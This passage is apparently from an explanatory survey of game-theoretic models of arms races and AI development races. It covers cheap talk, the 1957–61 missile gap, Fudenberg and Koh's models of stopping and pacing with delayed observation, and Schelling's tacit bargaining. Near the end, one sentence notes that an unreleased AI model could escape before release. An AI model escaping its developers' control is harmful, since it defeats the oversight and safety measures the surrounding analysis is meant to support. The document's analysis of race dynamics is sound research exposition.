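| Normal | above 0.36 | 64% | Dove | holds back only if the rival also said Dove |

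The most hostile players imitate peaceful ones. They intend to arm anyway, so they choose the message more likely to leave the rival unarmed. A Dove message leaves the rival unarmed 64% of the time, compared with 15% for a Hawk message.

Talk is still informative because the fairly tough players do not join in the imitation. They care most about matching their rival's choice to arm or hold back, and saying Hawk guarantees a match because two players who say Hawk both hold back, while a Hawk and a Dove both arm. A fairly tough player who said Dove would have to arm against everyone or risk being caught unarmed by a very tough one. The table gives the expected payoff of each plan for one player from each group.

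| Cost of arming | Say Hawk | Say Dove and arm | Say Dove and hold back if the rival says Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (very tough) | −0.08 | **−0.07** | −0.27 |
| 0.3 (fairly tough) | **−0.25** | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 (normal) | −0.51 | −0.57 | **−0.34** |

When two players have both said Dove, each knows there is a 25% chance that the other is very tough. At that risk, arming is worthwhile for players with costs below about 0.33. In the original chain, the next players to arm would have been those with costs between 0.21 and 0.33, but they all said Hawk. The lowest cost among the remaining normal players is 0.36, so none of them arms and the chain stops.

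How much this helps depends on how rare the players who always arm are. Without talk, both players arm in every row of this table. With talk, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the same distribution of costs gives:

| Players who always arm | Neither arms | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

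If players can talk, the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as hostile players become rarer, even though a race would be certain without talk. However, very tough players sometimes arm while normal players who believed them do not. Baliga and Sjöström show that this happens in every equilibrium with talk except those in which an arms race is certain. Even so, all types of player are better off than they would be without talk. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who in 1935 signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep it. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

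The result shows that talk can prevent an arms race but does not guarantee that it will. Players can always ignore each other's messages, and then the race is again certain. In a second informative equilibrium, the chance of peace is only about half even when hostile players are extremely rare. The players also need to share a rather strange language, in which two threats lead to peace but a threat and a friendly message lead to a race. Rivals with no history of contact seem unlikely to arrive at such a language.

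The equilibrium also requires the gain from arming alone to be small. With the costs above, it disappears once more than about 8% of players always arm. The large prizes in the previous section's races would put many more players in that group. If both players are certain to belong to it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and talk has no value.

### Messages from a third party

Messages from third parties can make the arms race worse. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in A's country who knows A's type and wants A to arm and B to hold back. The extremist can only send a public message. One of their examples is the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which they say helped to spark the Second Intifada.

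This version of the game includes players who never arm, because arming would cost them more than being caught unarmed. Suppose costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but *g* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.6. Then 10% of players always arm and 40% never do. Without an extremist, fear raises the share that arms to 20% and no further, so neither player arms in 64% of cases.

The extremist sends a provocative message only when A is a moderate who would otherwise hold back but can be frightened into arming. With these numbers, that means a cost between 0.22 and 0.40. B understands this, expects A to arm, and arms too unless it is one of the 40%. A expects that reaction and arms as well. Neither player can safely ignore the provocation alone, because the other can be expected to arm in response.

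B also arms more often when the extremist says nothing, 23% of the time instead of 20%, because B learns that A is not one of these moderates and the remaining possibilities are on average more threatening. Overall, the chance that neither player arms falls from 64% to 46%, and every type of A and B is worse off, including the most hawkish.

A pacifist in the extremist's position has no influence, because a pacifist would always send the more calming message and B would learn nothing from it. In games like chicken, the pacifist can affect the outcome and the provocateur cannot.

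### When the game is repeated

In the models so far, the players choose only once. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, repeats the game indefinitely and lets each side see the other's earlier choices. Once either player arms, each player arms in every later round unless it is a type that never arms. A player tempted to arm must therefore consider that it may start a race that would otherwise not happen.

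With the same numbers as in the extremist's game, only 5% of players arm in the first round if they value a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. In a single-round game, 10% would arm even against a rival sure to hold back, so the fear of starting a race restrains some aggressive players. Balsgaard's result requires players to value the next round more than half as much as the present one.

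Pacifists have opposite effects in the single-round and repeated games. If being caught unarmed becomes more damaging and the share of players who never arm falls from 40% to 20% as a result, the share that arms in a single round rises from 20% to 33%. In the repeated game, the share that arms falls from 5% to 3%, because an aggressor is now more likely to meet retaliation. Balsgaard concludes that states should show restraint only if others do.

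The thesis offers the model as an explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, forecasters expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but in 2015 there were nine. The model fits that outcome, but so do explanations based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics, and the number of nuclear states is not enough to determine which is right.

### The missile gap

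Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode to illustrate the effects of hidden capabilities. It is also a good test of the spiral model, because declassified records show what American officials believed at each stage.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched two Sputnik satellites soon afterwards. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it had organised mass production of such missiles. According to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), a CIA history, a paper by the agency's analysts that June accepted this as fact. The history compares the number of Soviet launchers that US intelligence projected in an estimate approved in February 1960 with the number that later analysis found:

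| | Actual | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviet Union had found its first missile too cumbersome to deploy widely and was waiting for a smaller one. In memoirs published in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, Khrushchev recalled worrying that an enemy could destroy the missile before it left its large launch pad.

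American analysts saw that Soviet missile tests were continuing but found no missiles deployed outside the test range. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and Day describes in *Of myths and missiles* how Air Force officers insisted that large numbers could be hidden in the rest. The Air Force also believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, so it expected a larger force.

In 1961, satellite photographs cast doubt on the missile gap, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that it was a hoax. A revised estimate, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, arguing that there had probably been about 50 by the middle of the year. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated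 a substantial missile force.

This part of the story fits the spiral model well, because officials who thought the rival hostile assumed it was arming and wanted to arm in response. Soon after taking office in January 1961, President Kennedy ordered faster work on the submarine-launched Polaris missile and on the "entire missile program", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *First Hundred Days New Frontier* (1961). His programme added ten Polaris submarines and 150 land-based Minuteman missiles, as Time's *Action in the E Ring* reports.

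The model explains what came next less well. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it took three or four weeks to find out that the gap was in America's favour. Yet late in 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed expanding the force of land-based and Polaris missiles from 122 to 1,887 by 1967. It estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 intercontinental launchers. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles.

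McNamara made his missile plan after the fear of an existing Soviet lead had gone, so that fear cannot explain it. He wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and then strike Soviet military targets as well as cities, and he was determined not to let the Soviet Union get far ahead later. Institutional interests probably mattered too. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the organisations assessing a threat often benefit when others accept the most alarming projection.

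Khrushchev's boasts don't fit the model's account of talk either. A player that has not armed and would rather avoid a race has no reason to claim that it is mass-producing missiles, because in a stag hunt the claim gives its rival a reason to arm. The claim makes more sense in a game of chicken, where a rival that expects toughness may back down. Khrushchev was pressing the West over Berlin at the time.

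In the memorandum, McNamara noted that American decisions would influence how many missiles the Soviet Union built. He rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race. By mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union had 205 to 235 launchers. Some of that growth may have been a response to the American build-up. But the September 1961 estimate had already forecast a rapid increase once the smaller missile was ready, so the launcher numbers alone are not enough to determine how much of the growth was a response.

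## Why both sides keep going when a stop is seen late

American officials took until 1961 to learn that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Slow news like this can prolong a race that both sides want to end. A developer that stops gains little until its rival finds out and stops too, and in the meantime it falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out in *Racing to Ruin* how slow the news has to be before neither side stops.

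### Two firms and one danger

Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed. Each can stop at any time, but a firm that stops cannot start again, so its technology level is the time it has spent developing. A firm's profits rise as its own level increases and fall as its rival's increases.

The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, so even a rival just behind it adds no risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them stopped long before. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and both keep earning from what they have built.

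Unlike the teams that choose a safety level once and for all, a firm that sees its rival stop can stop as well.

### When each firm sees the other stop

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another week. Continuing would raise all of the second firm's future profits by some percentage, but add a chance of losing them all. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is greater than the chance of loss. The discount rate does not matter, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

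The *ceiling* is the level at which the hazard catches up with this growth rate for two firms that are neck and neck. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling. The proof works backwards from the last firm:

1. If only one firm is still active at the ceiling, it stops, because going on would now cost more in risk than it adds in profit. This holds even if its rival stopped much earlier, since the model assumes that advancing never brings a larger proportional gain against a weaker rival.
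2. If both firms are active at the ceiling, either can stop knowing that the other will see it, become the last active firm and stop too. If it goes on instead, the best it can hope for is that its rival's technology stays where it is. Even then, going on would be worse than stopping.

The race also cannot end before the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Such a firm would be almost a monopolist. In the race, the last firm to stop faces a rival at least as advanced as the near-monopolist's rival, so it has at least as much reason to continue. The two firms also cannot stop together before that level, because each would gain by continuing alone for a while after the other stopped.

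One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart these limits can be. A firm at level *x* with a rival at level *y* has a market share of exp(*x*) / (exp(*x*) + exp(*y*)). It earns that share of a prize that grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as the firm advances. The hazard is 0.2 · exp(0.4 · *x*), where *x* here is the level of the more advanced firm. When the two firms are at the same level, advancing increases the prize at a rate of 0.3 and market share at a rate of 0.5, so the ceiling is where the hazard reaches 0.8.

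| | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping date | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The first row shows what the firms would choose under a binding agreement. Neither could then gain market share, so they would consider only the growth of the prize and stop when the hazard reached 0.3. Without such an agreement, stopping at the ceiling is an equilibrium with these numbers. Immediate observation therefore ends the race, but the hazard can still be very high by then.

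The firms do not always stop together. If market share is nearly twice as sensitive to technology as in this example, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops early and the other somewhat later, both below the ceiling. The first firm accepts a smaller share because its rival, facing weaker competition, then has less to gain from continuing and stops sooner, which ends the danger.

### How slow the news has to be

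Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News of the stop arrives at rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. The news is never false, but until it arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. An announcement would not solve this problem, because a firm that meant to keep going would make the same announcement.

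To isolate the effect of the lag, take two firms that have already reached the ceiling. Four numbers describe their situation:

- *r* is the rate at which they discount future profits.
- *λ* is the hazard, which is now constant.
- *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress increases its profits.
- *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them.

The hazard *λ* is larger than *α*, so a firm that knows its rival has stopped will stop at once. Both firms would most prefer to stop together immediately.

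The table gives the value of each course of action as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit. The last column uses Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, with *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25.

| Course of action | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1 / *r* | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1 / (*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never learns of it | 1 / (*r* + *λ* + *β*) | 0.74 |
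| One stops and the other follows when the news arrives | (1 + *ω* / *r*) / (*r* + *λ* + *β* + *ω*) | depends on *ω* |

In the first three rows, the denominator is the rate at which expected future profits shrink. If both firms race, discounting, the hazard and the rival's progress reduce those profits, while the firm's own progress increases them. A firm that stops alone gives up *α* but still faces the other three. In the last row, the firm is stopped alone only until news of its stop arrives, and after that each unit of profit is worth 1/*r*.

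Stopping first is better than racing forever if the fourth value is larger than the second. Multiplying out gives

(1 + *ω* / *r*) · (*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) > *r* + *λ* + *β* + *ω*

and after cancelling terms this becomes

*ω* > *r* · *α* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*)

With the example's numbers, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.75, or 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 years if time is measured in years. If news takes longer than that on average, and each firm expects its rival to continue until the rival hears of a stop, neither stops and disaster is certain.

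Racing forever is then an equilibrium, but not the only one. If each firm expected the other to stop today, both would stop. This is a kind of stag hunt, so talking could help the firms agree on a date to stop, though it could not prove that either had done so.

Surprisingly, firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is greater. If the hazard doubles to 2, the average lag they can tolerate rises from 15 years to 35. This is because the hazard hurts a firm that stops first only until its rival follows, but it hurts racing firms for as long as they race. A larger *β* also lets firms tolerate a longer lag, for the same reason.

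The longest tolerable lag can also be written as

(1 / *r*) · (*λ* − *α* + *β*) / *α*

If the technology becomes twice as fast in every respect, *λ*, *α* and *β* all double and the tolerable lag stays the same. The lag is short only if firms are very impatient or if a rival's progress harms a firm little compared with what the firm gains from its own. With the example's other numbers, the lag is about five years even when the hazard is barely above *α*, and real companies and states would probably hear of a rival's stop sooner. So if each firm is sure that the other would follow if it stopped, a realistic delay is unlikely to make endless racing an equilibrium.

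The example's numbers violate Fudenberg and Koh's condition that *r* be larger than *α* − *β*. The values in the table are still finite because *λ* is larger than *α*. Raising *r* to 0.3 satisfies the condition and shortens the tolerable lag from 15 years to five.

### The advantage of stopping second

If news of a stop arrives faster than the threshold, every equilibrium of this example ends with both firms stopping. But they may not stop immediately. Each would rather stop second, because the first to stop falls behind until its rival notices. This makes the race a *war of attrition*, a contest in which every moment of staying in harms both sides and the first to quit loses.

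The advantage of being second shrinks as news gets faster:

| Average lag | Stop first | Stop second | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.19 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 | 0.54 |
| 1 week | 9.77 | 9.90 | 0.14 |

While both firms hold out past the ceiling, each loses value at a rate of (*λ* − *α* + *β*) / *r*, or 7.5 times its current yearly profit per year, however short the lag. With an average lag of a week, a firm that holds out for about a week loses as much as it would gain by being second. Holding out much longer would make sense only for a firm that expected its rival to give in very soon.

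Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to derive an upper limit on how far the firms can overshoot the ceiling in any equilibrium. With the example's numbers, the limit applies once the average lag is below about 20 days. If the lag averages a week, the expected overshoot is at most five months, and the chance of a disaster during it is at most 42% at a hazard of 1 a year. If the lag averages a day, those limits fall to 15 days and 4%. The actual overshoot may be much shorter, since the limit has to hold for every equilibrium.

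### Doubting that the rival would stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop once it heard the news. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever the other does. *Trust* is a firm's belief that its rival is rational and would therefore stop too. If the probability of this is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*).

Rational firms can still cooperate in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope the other follows. Or both can stop together on a date each expects the other to keep, but then each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm that waits for proof loses a little if its rival has stopped, because the danger lasts longer. It gains if its rival never stops, because racing is then worth 1.18 and stopping alone only 0.74.

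How much trust each kind of cooperation needs depends on the lag. With the same numbers as before and an average lag of two years, there are three zones:

- **Low trust, below 8.7%.** Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. A firm that stops is too likely to be left behind.
- **Medium trust, from 8.7% to 17.4%.** Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever. Both are equilibria, because neither firm is willing to go first.
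- **High trust, above 17.4%.** Stopping first is better than racing forever, so two rational firms can no longer be certain to race to disaster.

Even in the high zone, two rational firms may both hold out, each hoping the other will stop first. But if one firm is very likely to hold out, a rival that has heard nothing from it can still believe it is rational and would follow if the rival stopped, so the rival does better to stop. This limits the chance that both hold out forever to the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. If each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, that chance is at most about 4% with a two-year lag.

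### Why faster news can make things worse

If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive because the rival will follow sooner. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped also becomes more attractive, because the proof arrives sooner. Faster news therefore helps firms that would stop one after the other but undermines a plan to stop together.

The next table shows both effects when the trust odds are 0.09, meaning an 8.3% chance that the rival is rational. The first two columns of values are for a rational rival that is stopping now, and the last two are for one that will continue until it learns of a stop.

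| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | **1.51** | 1.42 | 0.86 | **1.18** |
| 2 years | 1.51 | **1.53** | 0.95 | **1.18** |
| 1 year | 1.51 | **1.65** | 1.07 | **1.18** |
| 6 months | 1.51 | **1.75** | **1.20** | 1.18 |
| 1 month | 1.51 | **1.87** | **1.43** | 1.18 |

If a stop takes four years on average to be seen, a firm that expects its rival to stop today does best to stop too, but if the lag is two years, it does better to keep going until it sees proof that the rival has stopped. The rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls to 6.7 months (*ω* = 1.79). Every equilibrium is a race to disaster when the average lag is between that point and 2.3 years (*ω* = 0.43).

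As monitoring improves, cooperation can therefore disappear and then return in a different form. When news is fast and trust is this low, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium, so one firm has to stop first and the other follow. If neither will stop first, they may still keep racing. With an average lag of a month, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 38%.

Even the fastest monitoring cannot completely replace trust. If trust is below about 4.7%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when each firm sees the other's stop immediately.

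These levels of trust look strangely low. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example will gamble on a rival that is very probably irrational because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. But if the firms' beliefs are accurate, both firms are rational in only 0.7% of pairs. In the other 99.3%, at least one firm never stops, so disaster follows however long the lag is. The double effect of faster news therefore changes the overall chance of disaster by less than one percentage point in the example used to illustrate it.

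The gap can matter much more when the hazard is only slightly larger than the gain from advancing. With *λ* = 0.55, *r* = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, their formulas give a similar gap at a trust level of 75%. Rational firms can stop together if the average lag is longer than 3.2 years, and stopping first is worthwhile if it is shorter than about 15 months. Between these lags, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, even though both are rational in 56% of pairs. A monitoring system that cut the lag from four years to two would do harm, while one that cut it to a month would help.

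### Changing the assumptions

In the model, everyone knows the hazard, but actual estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, compared with the AI Futures Project's 75% for development at full speed. A rival that never stops may therefore be acting rationally, because if it believes the hazard is smaller than *α*, its best choice is to keep going even after the other firm has stopped. Low trust may mean that each firm suspects the other of being less worried. Evidence about the danger might change that, but faster news of a stop would not.

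The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. This suits a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses some unknown threshold, but not one that a finished system could cause years later. If the hazard stays where it was after both firms stop, a firm takes that risk either way, and only the increase in risk can restrain it. Its rule is then to stop once the proportional gain from advancing is no larger than

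*λ*′ / (*r* + *λ*)

where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard rises as the technology advances. In the market-share example, with *r* at 0.1, this expression never exceeds 0.4. The gain for two firms that are neck and neck is 0.8, so there is no longer a ceiling. A constant hazard would not restrain the firms at all, however large it was. Adding the same amount of risk at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

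Stopping first may also encourage a rival to continue, because if each active firm adds to the danger, a firm that stops makes the race safer for the one that remains. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a ceiling still exists, but the hazard from a single active firm determines it. If that hazard were half the hazard in the market-share example, the ceiling would rise from 3.5 years of development to 5.2.

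The proof that firms stop at the ceiling extends to more than two firms, as long as each sees every stop, but it assumes that the firms are equal. If one firm had more to gain from advancing, it could continue after its rival had stopped, and the rival would know this in advance. A leader with a large advantage and a laggard desperate to catch up might therefore behave differently from the two firms in the model.

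The two firms weigh the disaster only by the profits they would lose, so a ceiling that suits them can be far too high for everyone else the disaster would harm. If the firms also cared about other people's losses, they would act as if the stakes were higher. A follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), notes that this would make restraint easier to sustain.

The follow-up also lets firms change speed whenever they like. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped can no longer influence its rival. If it could start again, it could threaten to do so unless the rival stopped too, which might lead both to stop well below the ceiling. But the ceiling would no longer be guaranteed, because the proof depends on each stop being permanent.

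## When rivals slow down without an agreement

Two developers might keep to a slower pace without an agreement if each can resume racing when the other does. But they would have to settle on the same pace without talking about it.

### Meeting without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called this kind of problem *tacit bargaining*. He asked a few dozen people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no arranged place or time and no way to contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was a focal point because people chose it expecting the other person to expect it, though it was no better than any other spot.

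Rivals also disagree about which limit they want. Schelling tested games with a similar conflict. In one, two players won money only if both named the same side of a coin. Heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails did the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain less. A laggard in an AI race might likewise accept a limit that favours the leader if no other limit is as obvious. However, these were informal questionnaires, and the two winning outcomes differed by only $1 for each player.

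Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree. He asked players to imagine commanding one of two forces that each wanted territory but not a battle, and to draw on a map the line their troops would take up. Over 60% on each side drew it along the river, while the rest drew almost as many different lines as there were people. A commander who falls back to a river can be expected to hold it, but one who falls back a little further has no obvious place to stop. Similarly, the armies of the Second World War could keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom.

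By this standard, a halt to training new models is a usable limit, but a 20% slowdown is not, because a 15% slowdown would look much the same.

One side can sometimes supply the focal point. In another of Schelling's games, a player proposed the letter R, which paid that player best, and the organiser then cut off all communication. Eight of the nine players who received the proposal chose R anyway, since nobody had suggested anything else. A company that publicly names a limit might have a similar effect even if no rival replies.

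Tacit limits also carry less legal risk in the United States, where a joint pause might count as an illegal restriction of output. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a laboratory that independently decides to pause, without any express or implied agreement, is unlikely to meet the legal test for a conspiracy.

Schelling did not estimate how likely tacit bargaining is to succeed. Even if the companies find a limit, each must also want to keep to it.

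### A race against a moving threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. Each firm sees the other's capability at every moment, so they lack only a binding agreement.

A *safety threshold* rises at a constant rate *g*, which is less than 1. It could represent the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard depends on the size of the gap. In *Racing to Ruin* a pause ended the danger at once, but here the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the firm.

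As before, *r* is the discount rate, *α* measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers them.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans, each of which depends only on where the firms and the threshold stand now:

- **Racing.** Both firms go at full speed in every situation.
- **Pacing.** Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it, at speed *g*. If they are above it, they pause until it catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting is not worthwhile. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because only the more advanced firm counts. The leader chooses when, if ever, to slow down and let that happen.

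### Three ranges of danger

The result depends on the *effective hazard*, written *λ* here. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, rising danger. For two firms level at the threshold, the value of each outcome, as a multiple of current profit, is

pacing forever: 1 / (*r* − *g* · (*α* − *β*))

racing forever: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

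Pacing is worth more than racing if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth the firms give up by going slowly together. Below that level, neither firm will pace forever, because either can guarantee itself at least the value of racing by choosing to race.

A second cutoff determines whether mutual racing can be an equilibrium. Suppose a leader at the threshold faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader drops to speed *g*, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. So if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down is in the leader's own interest, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

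| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | yes | no |
| between the cutoffs | yes | yes |
| above (1 − *g*)*α* | no | yes |

The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts, the more often the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The same pattern appears in the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the risk of losing everything is below about 52%, and safe play is the only equilibrium when the risk is above about 92%. Between those values, both are equilibria.

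### Why slowing down alone does not pay

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh don't specify the unit of time. If it is a decade, the discount rate is 30% a year, the effective hazard is 9% a year and the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

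The leader starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, or one year of full-speed work. If it slows to half speed, its rival catches up after two years. The value of the slowdown depends on what happens then.

| Leader's choice | What the rival does once level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Slow down | keeps racing, so both race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down | paces, so both pace | 0.3699 |

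The two slow years are worth 0.150 in either case. The period after them is worth 0.345 if both firms race and 0.4 if both pace, before discounting reduces it to 55% of that value. Against a rival that always races, the leader loses its lead and gets only a short period of safety in return.

This is a stag hunt with rather favourable odds for the leader. If it slows down, it loses about 1.5% if the rival does not pace and gains about 7% if the rival does. On these numbers, the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace after catching up.

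Pacing is less likely when the lead is larger or the danger smaller. If the danger is 9% a year, a leader more than about 2.9 years ahead does better to race forever than to slow down at once, even if its rival is certain to pace. At 6% a year, that threshold falls to little more than five months. Pacing is therefore easiest between firms that are nearly level, which is also when the models of Armstrong and colleagues predict the most reckless racing.

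In the middle range, a firm stuck in a race cannot escape by setting an example. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, makes the same point about stag hunts, where the players' expectations must all change at once. Myerson thinks this requires a leader whom the players accept, and who can succeed only by proposing another equilibrium. An appeal for pacing could therefore work in the middle range but not below it, where each firm would gain by ignoring the appeal.

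Whether firms slow down also depends on how far above the threshold they already are. Suppose the hazard is a constant 9% a year whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If two equally advanced firms are more than about seven months of full-speed work above it, they lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race even under the pacing plan. But if safety work speeds up so that *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4% a year, and a 9% hazard is then high enough to rule out perpetual racing.

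### The threat of racing again

Under the pacing plan, if one firm gets ahead, its rival chases it until the two are level again, and then both go back to waiting for safety. Fudenberg and Koh also study a harsher plan, in which both firms pace until either deviates and then race forever.

They prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing. No other threat would do better, because mutual racing gives each firm the lowest payoff it can get in any equilibrium. In the worked case, breaking the pace would lower a firm's value from 0.4 to 0.345. The threat is believable even though carrying it out puts both firms in danger, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

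One false alarm would start a race that ends only in disaster. The threat also works only if firms do not forgive a breach. After a breach, both would be better off pacing again, and a firm that expected to be forgiven would have less to fear from cheating.

### Models the rival cannot see

AI companies work with models they have not released, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm keeps each new model internal for a time *L*. The model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm releases it.

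Suppose one firm secretly goes from speed *g* to full speed. Its rival doesn't notice until the first model developed at that speed comes out, after a lag of *L*, and by then the cheater has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If both race from that point, the cheater keeps the lead. With *g* at 1/2 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months.

If the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, cheating is worth

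*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*) · exp(−*a* · *L*)

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *β* · *g* + *λ* is the rate at which the cheater's expected profits shrink while its rival still paces, and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ* is the rate once both race. Without a lag, cheating is worth 1/*b*, the same as mutual racing. As the lag grows, the value rises towards 1/*a*. The longest tolerable lag is the one at which cheating and pacing are worth the same:

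*B*(*L*) = 1 / (*r* − *g* · (*α* − *β*))

With the other numbers from the worked case and a decade as the unit of time, this gives:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any |

A half-year lag still allows pacing over most of the middle range, but rules it out between firms that see only slightly more danger than the minimum. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this version regardless of the lag.

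Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to show their internal progress before release. They suggest that firms embed an evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. At a hazard of 5.5% a year, an evaluator that cut the lag from a year to three months would make pacing possible. Both firms would need one, because an evaluator in one company would not stop the other from cheating.

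Visibility helps here, unlike in the close races of Armstrong and colleagues' model, because firms can respond to what they see.

The assumption that a model is harmless until release is doubtful, since it could escape, or someone could steal or misuse it, before then. A secret race would then be dangerous from the start, and a company would be less tempted to cheat because the risk would begin before the profits.

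### Agreeing on where safety stands

Both firms in the model see exactly where the threshold is, but no instrument measures this for AI. Fudenberg and Koh do not model disagreements about how far safety has come. If one firm honestly believes that safety has come further than its rival thinks, it will look like a cheater. Under the harsher plan, that disagreement alone would start a race. Under the forgiving plan, the cautious firm would chase the confident one, wait for it to pause, and then see it move ahead again. The more optimistic firm would probably set the pace for both.

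Schelling's work suggests that tacit limits survive best when they are sharp, but under the pacing plan firms follow a smoothly rising line. A firm slightly above the line can always claim to be on it. Firms might do better with a coarser rule, such as releasing no stronger model until the current one passes a named test. They would sometimes wait longer than necessary, but a breach would be obvious.

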